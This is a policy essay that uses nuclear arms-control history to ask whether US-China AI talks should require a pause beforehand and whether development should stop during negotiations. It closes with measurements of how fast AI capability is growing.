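The Security Council made the suspension compulsory on July 31, 2006. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports in *The U.N. Resolutions* that Iran was willing to negotiate but refused to suspend enrichment. The Council had passed five more resolutions by June 2010. The Arms Control Association's *What the UN Security Council Resolutions Say (and Don't Say)* notes that Russia's ambassador called the suspension an "interim measure" until the parties resolved the dispute. Iranian leaders had already seen the Europeans treat an interim halt as a step toward a permanent one.

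The number of centrifuges grew throughout the standoff.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Position on talks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 164 | The United States is outside the talks |
| Early 2009 | About 5,400 | The United States is about to drop its condition |
| January 2010 | 8,610 | Talks no longer depend on suspension |
| August 2013 | 19,134 | Three months before the interim agreement |

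The early 2009 figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *Iran Still Rebuffs IAEA Requests*. The last figure is the sum of the counts for the main plant at Natanz and a second site at Fordow in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013). It leaves out several hundred machines at a pilot plant. The totals overstate what Iran could produce at the time because many of the centrifuges stood idle. In January 2010, for example, Iran was feeding uranium into only 3,772 of the 8,610.

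### What brought the interim agreement

President Barack Obama's administration dropped the condition in the spring of 2009. The Washington Times (2009) quotes US officials who said Iran might be allowed to go on enriching for a while during negotiations. The administration now sought suspension as an outcome of the talks, and the Arms Control Association reported that spring that it remained a key American objective.

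Agreement still took more than four years. The *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013), which Iran signed with six powers on November 24, 2013, lasted six months and could be renewed. Iran agreed to enrich no uranium above 5 percent, dilute or convert its stock of 20 percent material, install no more centrifuges and start none of the idle ones. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. The six powers suspended some sanctions, released some of Iran's oil money and promised no new nuclear sanctions while the deal ran. They also accepted that a final settlement would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme." About 10,000 centrifuges kept running, although the six UN resolutions required Iran to stop them all.

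Secretary of State John Kerry (2013) defended the Iran deal in *Interview With George Stephanopoulos of ABC on Iran Deal* by saying that Iran had offered major concessions in 2003, when it had 164 centrifuges. Nobody took the offer, he said, and as a result Iran now had 19,000. He was answering critics who wanted Iran to dismantle centrifuges before it got any sanctions relief. The IAEA dates the completion of the first 164-centrifuge cascade to 2006, but this hardly affects his argument.

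When Iran installed the centrifuges is a bigger problem for Kerry's argument. Fox News' *Iran enrichment capacity expanded dramatically on Obama's watch* pointed out that roughly 74 percent were installed after Obama took office. Iran added about 150 machines a month while the United States insisted on suspension, and about 250 a month between early 2009 and August 2013, when the United States no longer did. Unconditional talks evidently slowed the work no more than the condition had.

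Critics of Kerry's account say that sanctions forced Iran to agree to terms. Iran had lost about $120 billion in oil revenue since the start of 2012, and its economy was about a quarter smaller than it would have been on its earlier path, according to US government figures from July 2014 reproduced in USIP's *Kerry & US on Nuke Talks Extension*. Kerry himself credited the sanctions. Iranian voters elected Rouhani president in June 2013 after he promised to seek sanctions relief.

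Sanctions explain why Iran wanted a deal so badly in 2013, but not why it accepted this one. Iran had been under the same pressure for more than a year without agreeing to suspend enrichment, and the agreement it signed let enrichment continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) notes that sanctions slowed the program, yet Iran's ability to produce bomb material still improved before the final deal. Sanctions seem to have made Iran willing to limit enrichment but not to stop it completely.

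The sanctions also did not depend on Washington's refusal to talk. The Security Council passed its sixth and toughest resolution in June 2010, more than a year after Washington had dropped its condition. A government can demand a halt and punish the other side for refusing while still meeting with it, roughly as the United States did from 2009 onward. Holding out for the condition before then brought some diplomatic unity, but it gave Iran time to add about 5,000 centrifuges.

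Iran's restraint in 2013 suggests a better way to get a halt than demanding one before talks. Iran installed only four more centrifuges of its basic type between the IAEA's August and November reports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Rouhani had taken office in August, and nobody had yet signed an agreement. The pause was probably a signal of good faith, and it was easier to give because Washington had not made it a condition for meeting. The full deal came in 2015 but later collapsed, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

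### Existing stocks and the fissile material treaty

Some conditions concern what a treaty would cover. A proposed treaty on fissile material would ban producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993, and the job of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 member states can start negotiations only by consensus.

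The states disagreed at once over existing stocks. A ban on new production alone would give countries with large stocks a permanent advantage, so states with smaller stocks wanted the treaty to cover existing material too. Most states with large stocks did not. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, negotiated a mandate that mentioned only a ban on production. His report made existing stocks a subject for negotiation instead of a possible precondition, by saying that any delegation could raise them once talks began.

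A committee to negotiate a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons met for a few weeks in 1998, achieved nothing and lapsed. In 2009 the Conference on Disarmament adopted a program of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the program's implementation. Pakistan wanted assurance beforehand that the treaty would deal with existing stocks, because India had more material. India had also just gained access to foreign reactor fuel, which freed its own uranium for weapons. The treaty still has no negotiated text.

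Pakistan kept producing in the meantime. Outside analysts estimated that it had 70 to 90 warheads around 2010 and about 170 by 2025. India's arsenal grew at a similar rate, so Pakistan did not overtake it, but delay was still close to what Pakistan wanted because it avoided a rule that would have fixed its disadvantage in law. The other states could not easily win its agreement by including old material, because that would have opened their own stockpiles to inspection or cuts.

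The consensus rule made this much worse. If each of 65 states were 99 percent likely to accept a mandate, and each decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be only 52 percent, compared with 98 percent for two states. Supporters of the treaty have suggested negotiating it elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines, but Pakistan could then stay out, and its production is one of the main things the treaty is meant to stop.

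Finished models and chips are AI's equivalent of existing stocks. Most proposals for a pause leave finished models in use, so the country with the best models and the most chips would keep them. A country that was behind could fairly object, as Pakistan did, that the treaty covered only future production. A formula like Shannon's might let the United States and China begin talks without settling this, since neither needs the consent of 63 other countries. One determined objector could do much more damage in the UN's AI dialogue if its members adopted a consensus rule for negotiating limits.

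### China's empty chair

In 2020 the first Trump administration made China's participation in talks a condition for extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and was due to expire in February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it by up to five years. Russia wanted the extension. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June, the American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs.

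China refused the American demand to join the talks. Its arsenal was a small fraction of the size of the American or Russian one, and Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, said China would be happy to join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The demand gave China no reason to join, because China had nothing at stake in whether New START survived.

The administration then stopped insisting on immediate Chinese participation and asked Russia for a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including the short-range ones that New START left out. In October Russia offered to freeze its total for a year if the United States did the same and extended the treaty for that year. The Americans wanted to define what counted as a warhead and how inspectors would check the freeze, while the Russians wanted no added terms. The two sides were still arguing when Trump lost the election in November.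 President Joe Biden extended New START for the full five years without conditions, and the two countries never agreed on the freeze.

This episode partly supports the case for using conditions as leverage. By withholding something Russia wanted, the administration got Moscow to offer a limit on all its warheads, which no earlier treaty had contained. But the administration had already spent the weeks negotiators needed to settle the terms of that limit on its demand to China. The pressure worked on Russia and not on China because only Russia wanted what it would get by meeting the condition.

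New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Trump wants a new deal that includes China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The article reports that China has more than 600 warheads and that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Outside researchers had estimated the Chinese total at about 320 in 2020. China would probably have expanded its arsenal even without the American demand to include it, but the arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020, and China would now enter talks in a stronger position.

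China has traditionally refused to discuss nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi left this condition out of his statement for the three-way meeting with Trump and Putin on November 19, 2026. The omission may mean that China is becoming more flexible, but it is weak evidence. That same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked him to give up 2,000.

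The meeting brought all three countries together, six years after the photograph of the empty chairs, by leaving out any steps toward limiting arsenals. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

### Taiwan and the suspended nuclear talks

China and the United States held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was holding off on another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The American negotiators could do nothing about this linkage because they had no authority over arms sales, and US law commits the government to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan.

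The suspension did not stop the sales. The United States announced a package worth about $2 billion that October and another worth about $11 billion in December 2025. The nuclear talks did not resume in their old form, but the Arms Control Association reports that officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026, on the sidelines of larger gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

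The linkage failed to win a concession, but it may have had other purposes. China gave up almost nothing by protesting this way, because its arsenal was growing and it had little wish to discuss limits. It also showed that nuclear talks would depend partly on how the United States acted on Taiwan, which may matter to a later American president.

Beijing applied the link selectively. Four months after suspending the nuclear talks, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons, although the arms sales to Taiwan had not stopped. A government can evidently suspend one set of talks over a dispute and still negotiate on a related subject. AI talks might therefore survive the next dispute over Taiwan, though neither government's published terms for the new dialogue protect them from it.

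### Who gains while nobody talks

A condition for talks is a bet on the other side giving in before the delay does too much harm. Suppose a government can open talks today or insist on its condition for another year. Let *q* be the chance that the other side accepts within the year, *k* what the government gains if it does, and *g* the ground the government loses if it does not. Insisting pays when

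*q* × *k* > (1 − *q*) × *g*.

If winning the condition is worth twice as much as avoiding a year's delay, insisting on it makes sense only if the chance of winning it is better than one in three. If the government loses nothing by waiting, *g* is zero and even a tiny chance makes it worth insisting.

For the United States in 2006, *g* was large, because Iran was building and the United States gained nothing comparable from the delay. For China in 2024, *g* was probably negative, because its arsenal was growing faster than the American one and each year without talks improved its position. Pakistan has been in a similar position since 2009. Refusing to talk was risky for Washington but did little harm to Beijing and Islamabad, which helps explain why those two could keep refusing.

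The size of *q* depends heavily on whether the other side can meet the condition without conceding the main issue in the talks. Iran could do that in 2004, when a suspension was voluntary and reversible and left the future of enrichment to the talks. By 2006 Iranian leaders had good reason to think that the governments demanding suspension wanted nothing else. China could not join the 2020 talks on American terms without exposing its small arsenal to limits designed for large ones. Washington could not satisfy Beijing over Taiwan without weakening a partner it had promised to help arm.

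These cases probably make conditions look somewhat worse than they are. Governments tend to set conditions when relations are already bad, and talks between such governments often fail with or without them. Iran's faster building after 2009 shows that removing a condition does not by itself produce an agreement. Historians also have less to write about when a state meets a condition quickly and quietly, so the record probably leaves out some successes.

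### A pause as the price of a meeting

Suppose the US government refused to negotiate limits on AI until Chinese companies stopped training more capable models. Like the demand made of Iran, this would require the other side to stop before talks began. But in that dispute only Iran was expanding its nuclear program, while American and Chinese companies are both training new models, so a year without talks does not automatically favor the side that refuses the condition.

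Whether Washington would lose by waiting depends first on how the gap between American and Chinese AI developers is changing. If Chinese developers are catching up, as industry leaders increasingly suggest, each year the United States refuses to talk leaves it with less to offer or threaten. If the American lead is steady or growing, delay hurts China more. Chip controls could widen or narrow the gap.

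The harm from delaying talks also depends on what Washington fears. A government that mainly fears China's progress can regard a year without talks as harmless so long as its own companies stay ahead. But if it fears losing control of AI, delay is harmful whichever country is ahead, because models become more capable in both. In the formula, *g* is then large for both countries. The people most worried about AI therefore have the least reason to make talks conditional on a pause, however much they want one. Most of them don't set that condition, and the MIRI draft treaty, Amodei's proposals and the Sanders and Casar bill don't require China to pause before talks begin.

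China is behind, so its main goal is to catch up, and whether it could accept a pause without giving up that goal depends on the terms. If China had to stop indefinitely while American companies kept training, it would give up the goal entirely, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse. A stop of, say, three months in both countries would leave the gap about the same and both sides free to resume. That would be more like the 2004 suspension, and it might be acceptable for the same reasons.

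Iran accepted that suspension as temporary, then learned that the Europeans had a permanent one in mind. Chinese officials can read proposals for an AI halt that might last decades, and they could reasonably suspect that a three-month pause was the first step toward one. An American president who wanted only three months would have to say what sort of AI development the United States would accept afterward. The six powers did this for Iran in 2013, when they included continued enrichment in the interim text.

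A pause in AI training is also a weak precondition because it is hard to verify. Inspectors in Iran could report that four centrifuges had been installed over three months, but nobody can yet count training runs in another country with anything like that precision. Washington would be demanding a concession it could not confirm, and the talks would open with an argument about cheating.

Current estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models differ too much to show which country is gaining while the governments are not negotiating. Evaluators could give both countries' best models the same unpublished tests every three months and publish the gap, using unreleased models where they can get access. A year of results would show which country was gaining, which would help settle whether setting a condition for opening talks makes sense.

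One government could test the other's intentions by privately proposing a pause of fixed length that bound both countries, with a starting date and a written statement of what each could do when it ended. If the other refused while insisting that it wanted limits, then its goal is probably to continue training, and a tougher precondition would only add delay. If it accepted, the two governments would have their pause without either having first refused to meet. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly made such an offer.

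## Should development stop while negotiators talk?

Two governments that agree to negotiate must decide what their laboratories may do during the talks. A halt in development keeps the technology from advancing beyond what the draft agreement covers, but it can also remove the pressure to reach a deal. Cold War governments negotiated during halts that both sides observed, during a halt that only one side observed, and while both sides were arming as fast as they could.

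### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. On March 31, 1958, days after finishing its largest test series yet, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests and asked the others to do the same.

Before offering to stop nuclear tests, President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could check compliance with a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. On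 August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did too, with talks on a permanent ban to start on October 31.

All three countries then hurried to test before the deadline. According to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations said his country would keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British total for the year. AI companies that knew the starting date of a pause would have the same reason to start their largest training runs early.

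The halt in nuclear testing began in early November 1958 and lasted 34 months, longer than anyone had planned. In August 1959 the United States extended its one-year promise not to test by two months, and the Soviet Union said it would not test again until another country did. As TIME pointed out, the United States now had to either take the blame for resuming tests first or let the halt continue without inspections, and it chose to let the halt continue.

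The negotiators came fairly close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had agreed on a ban that excluded small underground tests, which a separate moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled both points collapsed. A year later, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, concluded that the Soviet negotiators meant "to avoid a prompt conclusion" (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Geneva talks).

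On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Kennedy later said that it had prepared secretly for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

The nuclear tests carried out after the 1958–1961 moratorium roughly made up for those it had prevented. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958. At that average rate, the three countries would have carried out about 160 more between November 1958 and the end of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200, some of them underground, in the last 16 months of that period. An AI pause could end the same way, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving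 training methods while large training runs were on hold.

In his address of March 2, 1962, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said that after 353 negotiating sessions, the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium." He argued that the Soviet Union had no reason to accept a treaty with inspectors while an unchecked halt was already keeping the West from testing. Keeping American laboratories ready in case the halt failed had also proved impossible, he said, because leading scientists would not keep preparing experiments that might never take place.

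His point about scientists is weaker for AI, because engineers at AI companies would still have existing models to run, sell and study during a pause. His point about secret preparation is stronger, because preparing a training run means writing code and collecting data, which looks like ordinary work.

The halt probably did not cause the talks to fail. The two sides disagreed about inspection before it began and after it ended, and the U-2 affair would have hurt any negotiation. But the halt gave the Soviet Union most of what it wanted from a treaty without requiring it to admit inspectors, and there was no agreed end date that might have forced a decision.

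### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

Kennedy still halted tests, but on a smaller scale. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while negotiators met, but said he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). The meetings failed, and the tests resumed in February.

On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, eight weeks after the speech. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the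 Historian's *Editorial Note* on it.

The pledge was easy to keep because neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and easy to check because each could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from outside its borders. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea but not underground, which removed the dispute over inspectors. The United States had suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarreling openly with China, which opposed any test ban.

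So the speech probably helped Khrushchev act on a decision he already had other reasons to make. The treaty also did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground and became routine. A quick AI agreement could have the same defect if it stopped the large training runs that satellites can find but did not restrict smaller runs or better methods.

### When the other side believes a halt, and when it follows

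The psychologist Charles Osgood published a theory of such gestures in 1962. He advised a government facing a hostile rival to announce a small unilateral step, take it on schedule and invite the other side to respond in its own way. The step should be easy to confirm and leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival responded, the government would take a larger step. If not, it would continue with small ones for a while before giving up.

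The summer of 1963 fits this pattern well. The Soviet Union published Kennedy's speech in full and stopped jamming American radio broadcasts, the two governments set up a hotline between their capitals, and the treaty followed. Kennedy's step drew criticism at home, where one newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

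Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, puts more weight on cost. In his account, a step reassures a rival only if a government that wants mutual restraint is more willing to take the risk than one that is waiting to exploit it. Let *t* be the rival's initial belief that the government is sincere, *a* the chance that a sincere government would take the step, and *b* the chance that an insincere one would. After seeing the step, the rival should believe in the government's sincerity with probability

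*ta* / [*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*].

Suppose the rival initially sees a 30 percent chance that the government is sincere, and thinks a sincere government would take the step 80 percent of the time. If an insincere one would take it 70 percent of the time, seeing the step raises the rival's estimate only to 33 percent. If an insincere government would lose so much from the step that it would take it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 77 percent. A rival that would lose twice as much from being cheated as it would gain from mutual restraint should follow only if its estimate is above 67 percent.

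The Soviet halt of March 1958 was a weak signal by this standard. A country that has just finished its tests needs months to study the results, so even an insincere government would be willing to stop. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and the results broadly supported it, though experiments with people playing for small sums are weak evidence of how governments with nuclear weapons behave.

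Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to join the moratorium. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and that the United States needed to continue its own to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

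A government gives up a lot when it halts testing for 18 months while its rival continues, and Kydd's formula suggests that the Soviet halt should have persuaded people. It did persuade some. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest American tests, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. A halt can prove that a government is sincere, but it cannot make a rival want to stop too. The Reagan administration had its own reasons to test and would not have stopped even if it had fully trusted Gorbachev.

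Kydd thinks that larger steps, including the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, eventually convinced American leaders that Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims. A government planning to expand would hardly have taken such steps.

If American AI companies stopped development on their own, Chinese leaders could believe they were sincere and still use the time to catch up. Those leaders would be more likely to reciprocate if they already feared losing control of their own models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is small and announced in advance, as Osgood recommended, but Chinese officials cannot see whether it happens. Outside evaluators could confirm it publicly with little burden on the company.

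Halts to nuclear testing worked better in the 1990s. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. The US halt also stopped Britain, which tested in Nevada. Negotiations on a complete test ban opened in January 1994. France and China both tested during the talks, but the other three countries did not resume testing. All five signed the treaty in September 1996, though it has never entered into force.

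Conditions were unusually good for that halt. The Cold War was over, and the United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, so its scientists would have learned relatively little from another. AI developers still learn a great deal from each new model, so they would lose much more by stopping.

### Multiple warheads and the first strategic arms talks

The United States and the Soviet Union held their first strategic arms talks without pausing weapons development. The talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, and ended 30 months later, on May 26, 1972, with two signed agreements. During that time the United States began to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. These warheads are known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

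The first American flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles took place on August 16, 1968. Critics in the Senate saw that time was short. In a 1969 speech in the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie explained that each country could count the other's missile launchers from a distance, but not the warheads on each missile. It could, however, watch flight tests. If both countries stopped testing before the missiles were ready, each could check the other without inspectors. After deployment, he argued, a limit would require detailed inspections on the ground.

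Senator Edward Brooke had already proposed a mutual moratorium on testing and deployment, with the support of Muskie and forty other senators. In July 1969, the government's arms control agency suggested that the United States suspend its multiple-warhead tests if the Soviet Union did the same and started no more long-range missiles on land or at sea. Wheeler described the proposal to the secretary of defense in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. The Joint Chiefs opposed it, and President Richard Nixon let the tests continue.

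On April 8, 1970, the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, testified to a Senate subcommittee about how multiple warheads and missile defenses affected the talks (York 1970, *Statement by Herbert F. York Before the Subcommittee on Arms Control*). The next day the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both sides to immediately suspend further deployment of all strategic nuclear weapons, offensive and defensive. The resolution did not bind the president. The first missiles with multiple warheads went on duty in June 1970, and a submarine went on patrol with such missiles the following March.

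Negotiators discussed a ban in Vienna that spring. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment but demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which it had not yet begun. Washington could not verify the Soviet version, and the American version would have left the United States with a nearly finished system and the Soviet Union with none.

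The 1972 agreements limited missile defenses and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, but *Easing The Tensions*, a history from Atomic Archive, notes that they did not address multiple warheads. During the talks, the Soviet Union increased its land-based long-range missiles from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the American number had not changed since 1967. The freeze therefore preserved a lead in launchers that the Soviet Union had already built, and it left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

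The Soviet Union tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975, about five years after the United States. By common estimates, the United States went from about 4,000 strategic warheads in 1970 to more than 9,000 in 1980, and the Soviet Union from fewer than 2,000 to more than 6,000. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each, so by the late 1970s American planners worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles.

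One justification for putting multiple warheads on a missile (MIRV) was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that these defenses were limited, and the 1972 treaty kept them that way. By then the new warheads were in service, and the military did not want to remove them. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center study, calls the episode Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger's "MIRV mistake." Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

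Soviet leaders might never have accepted even an early halt if it left them without tests of their own. Their response is unknown because Washington never made them a simple offer to stop flight tests without inspectors.

AI negotiators could miss a similar moment, since a large training run is much easier to detect than a copy of the finished model. If companies train the models that governments most want to prevent while talks continue, the negotiators' problem may become much harder.

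### Arming and talking after 1979

NATO's decision of December 12, 1979, is the best historical argument against stopping. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO announced that it would place 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and would meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Its members would start preparing for the deployment at once, but the talks could reduce or cancel it.

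Many people in the West wanted both sides to stop instead. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called for a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people marched for it in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, declared a unilateral halt to SS-20 deployment in the European part of the Soviet Union. NATO rejected it because the Soviets already had hundreds of the missiles and NATO had none of its new ones.

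The negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1981, and the United States proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. They had produced no agreement by November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out on November 23, the day after the West German parliament approved the deployment. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. On December 8, 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

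People who favor leverage say that the deployment produced the treaty. Soviet leaders had no reason to give up the SS-20 in exchange for missiles that existed only in NATO's plans, and they expected protesters to stop the deployment. Once the American missiles were in place, some of them within minutes' flight of Soviet territory, Soviet leaders stood to gain from removing both sides' missiles. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place.

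Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev and to the peace movement. After the deployment began, the Soviets walked out and negotiations stopped for about 16 months, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack. The Soviet position changed only after Gorbachev took over, wanting to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. Reagan's offer to eliminate all the missiles was partly an answer to the protesters, and some of his advisers liked it because they expected the Soviets to refuse.

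The two readings are compatible. NATO's deployment meant Gorbachev could get Western missiles removed in exchange for his own, and his different aims explain why he took a deal his predecessors had rejected. The deployment was probably necessary for a treaty that removed so many Soviet missiles, but it was not enough, and nobody in 1983 could have counted on Gorbachev coming to power.

The method also depended on weapons that their owners could destroy. Crews cut up or blew up the missiles while inspectors watched. A government that trained a more dangerous model as a bargaining chip could promise to delete it, but the other side could not be sure that every copy was gone, and the engineers would still know how to build another. If the model escaped human control during testing, a later treaty would not help.

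Data centers would be more useful to bargain with than models. A country could build them during the talks without starting larger training runs, then offer to leave them idle or open them to inspectors. Its rival would see the threat growing, but neither country would have created the system both feared. With the data centers already built, however, the country could more quickly break a promise not to train larger models, so its rival would need some assurance about what the chips were doing.

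### Halts and races compared

| Talks | What the parties did meanwhile | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1958–61 | All three stopped, without inspections | Nothing |
| Test ban, summer 1963 | Stopped atmospheric tests only | A ban that allowed underground tests |
| Strategic arms, 1969–72 | Both kept arming | Limits on launchers and defenses, none on warheads |
| Missiles in Europe, 1981–87 | Both deployed | Elimination of all the missiles |
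| Complete test ban, 1994–96 | The United States, Russia and Britain stopped, while France and China tested | A treaty that never entered into force |

These cases do not show that a halt makes agreement more likely. Governments signed agreements with and without one, and five cases with such different politics are too few to support a success rate. The cases show more about how building during talks affects what an agreement can still limit. It did not prevent agreement on missiles, because the two sides could count and destroy them afterward. It did much more harm with multiple warheads, because the best time to set a simple, checkable limit passed while the negotiators were still meeting.

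### How far AI could move during a negotiation

AI is changing much faster than missile forces did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracked a measure called the time horizon for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In November they reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a negotiation of *m* months it would therefore grow by a factor of

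2^(*m* / 3.6).

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 40 hours, if the trend held, that task length would grow about tenfold during a one-year negotiation, to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Over 30 months, the length of the first strategic arms talks, it would grow about 320-fold, to about 12,900 hours, or more than six working years. The Soviet Union's land-based missile force grew by about half during those talks.

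Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over 30 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent error either way would put the 30-month rise between about 190-fold and 610-fold. The time horizons are less certain than the doubling time. When Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March 2026, the estimate for one model was about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

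In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon 320 times as long therefore does not make a model 320 times as capable. The finding describes past models, so it does not establish how difficult the step from weeks to years would be.

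The tasks also differ from most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its original tasks were mainly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer could score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and the people who set the human times usually knew little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task in the set is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

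Results from inside companies are lower. OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with horizons estimated from benchmarks, using an 80 percent success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

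AI models perform worst on tasks where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even on this task, METR's rating of the best models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar."

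Progress could also be faster than the trend suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, the doubling time could shorten further during long talks.

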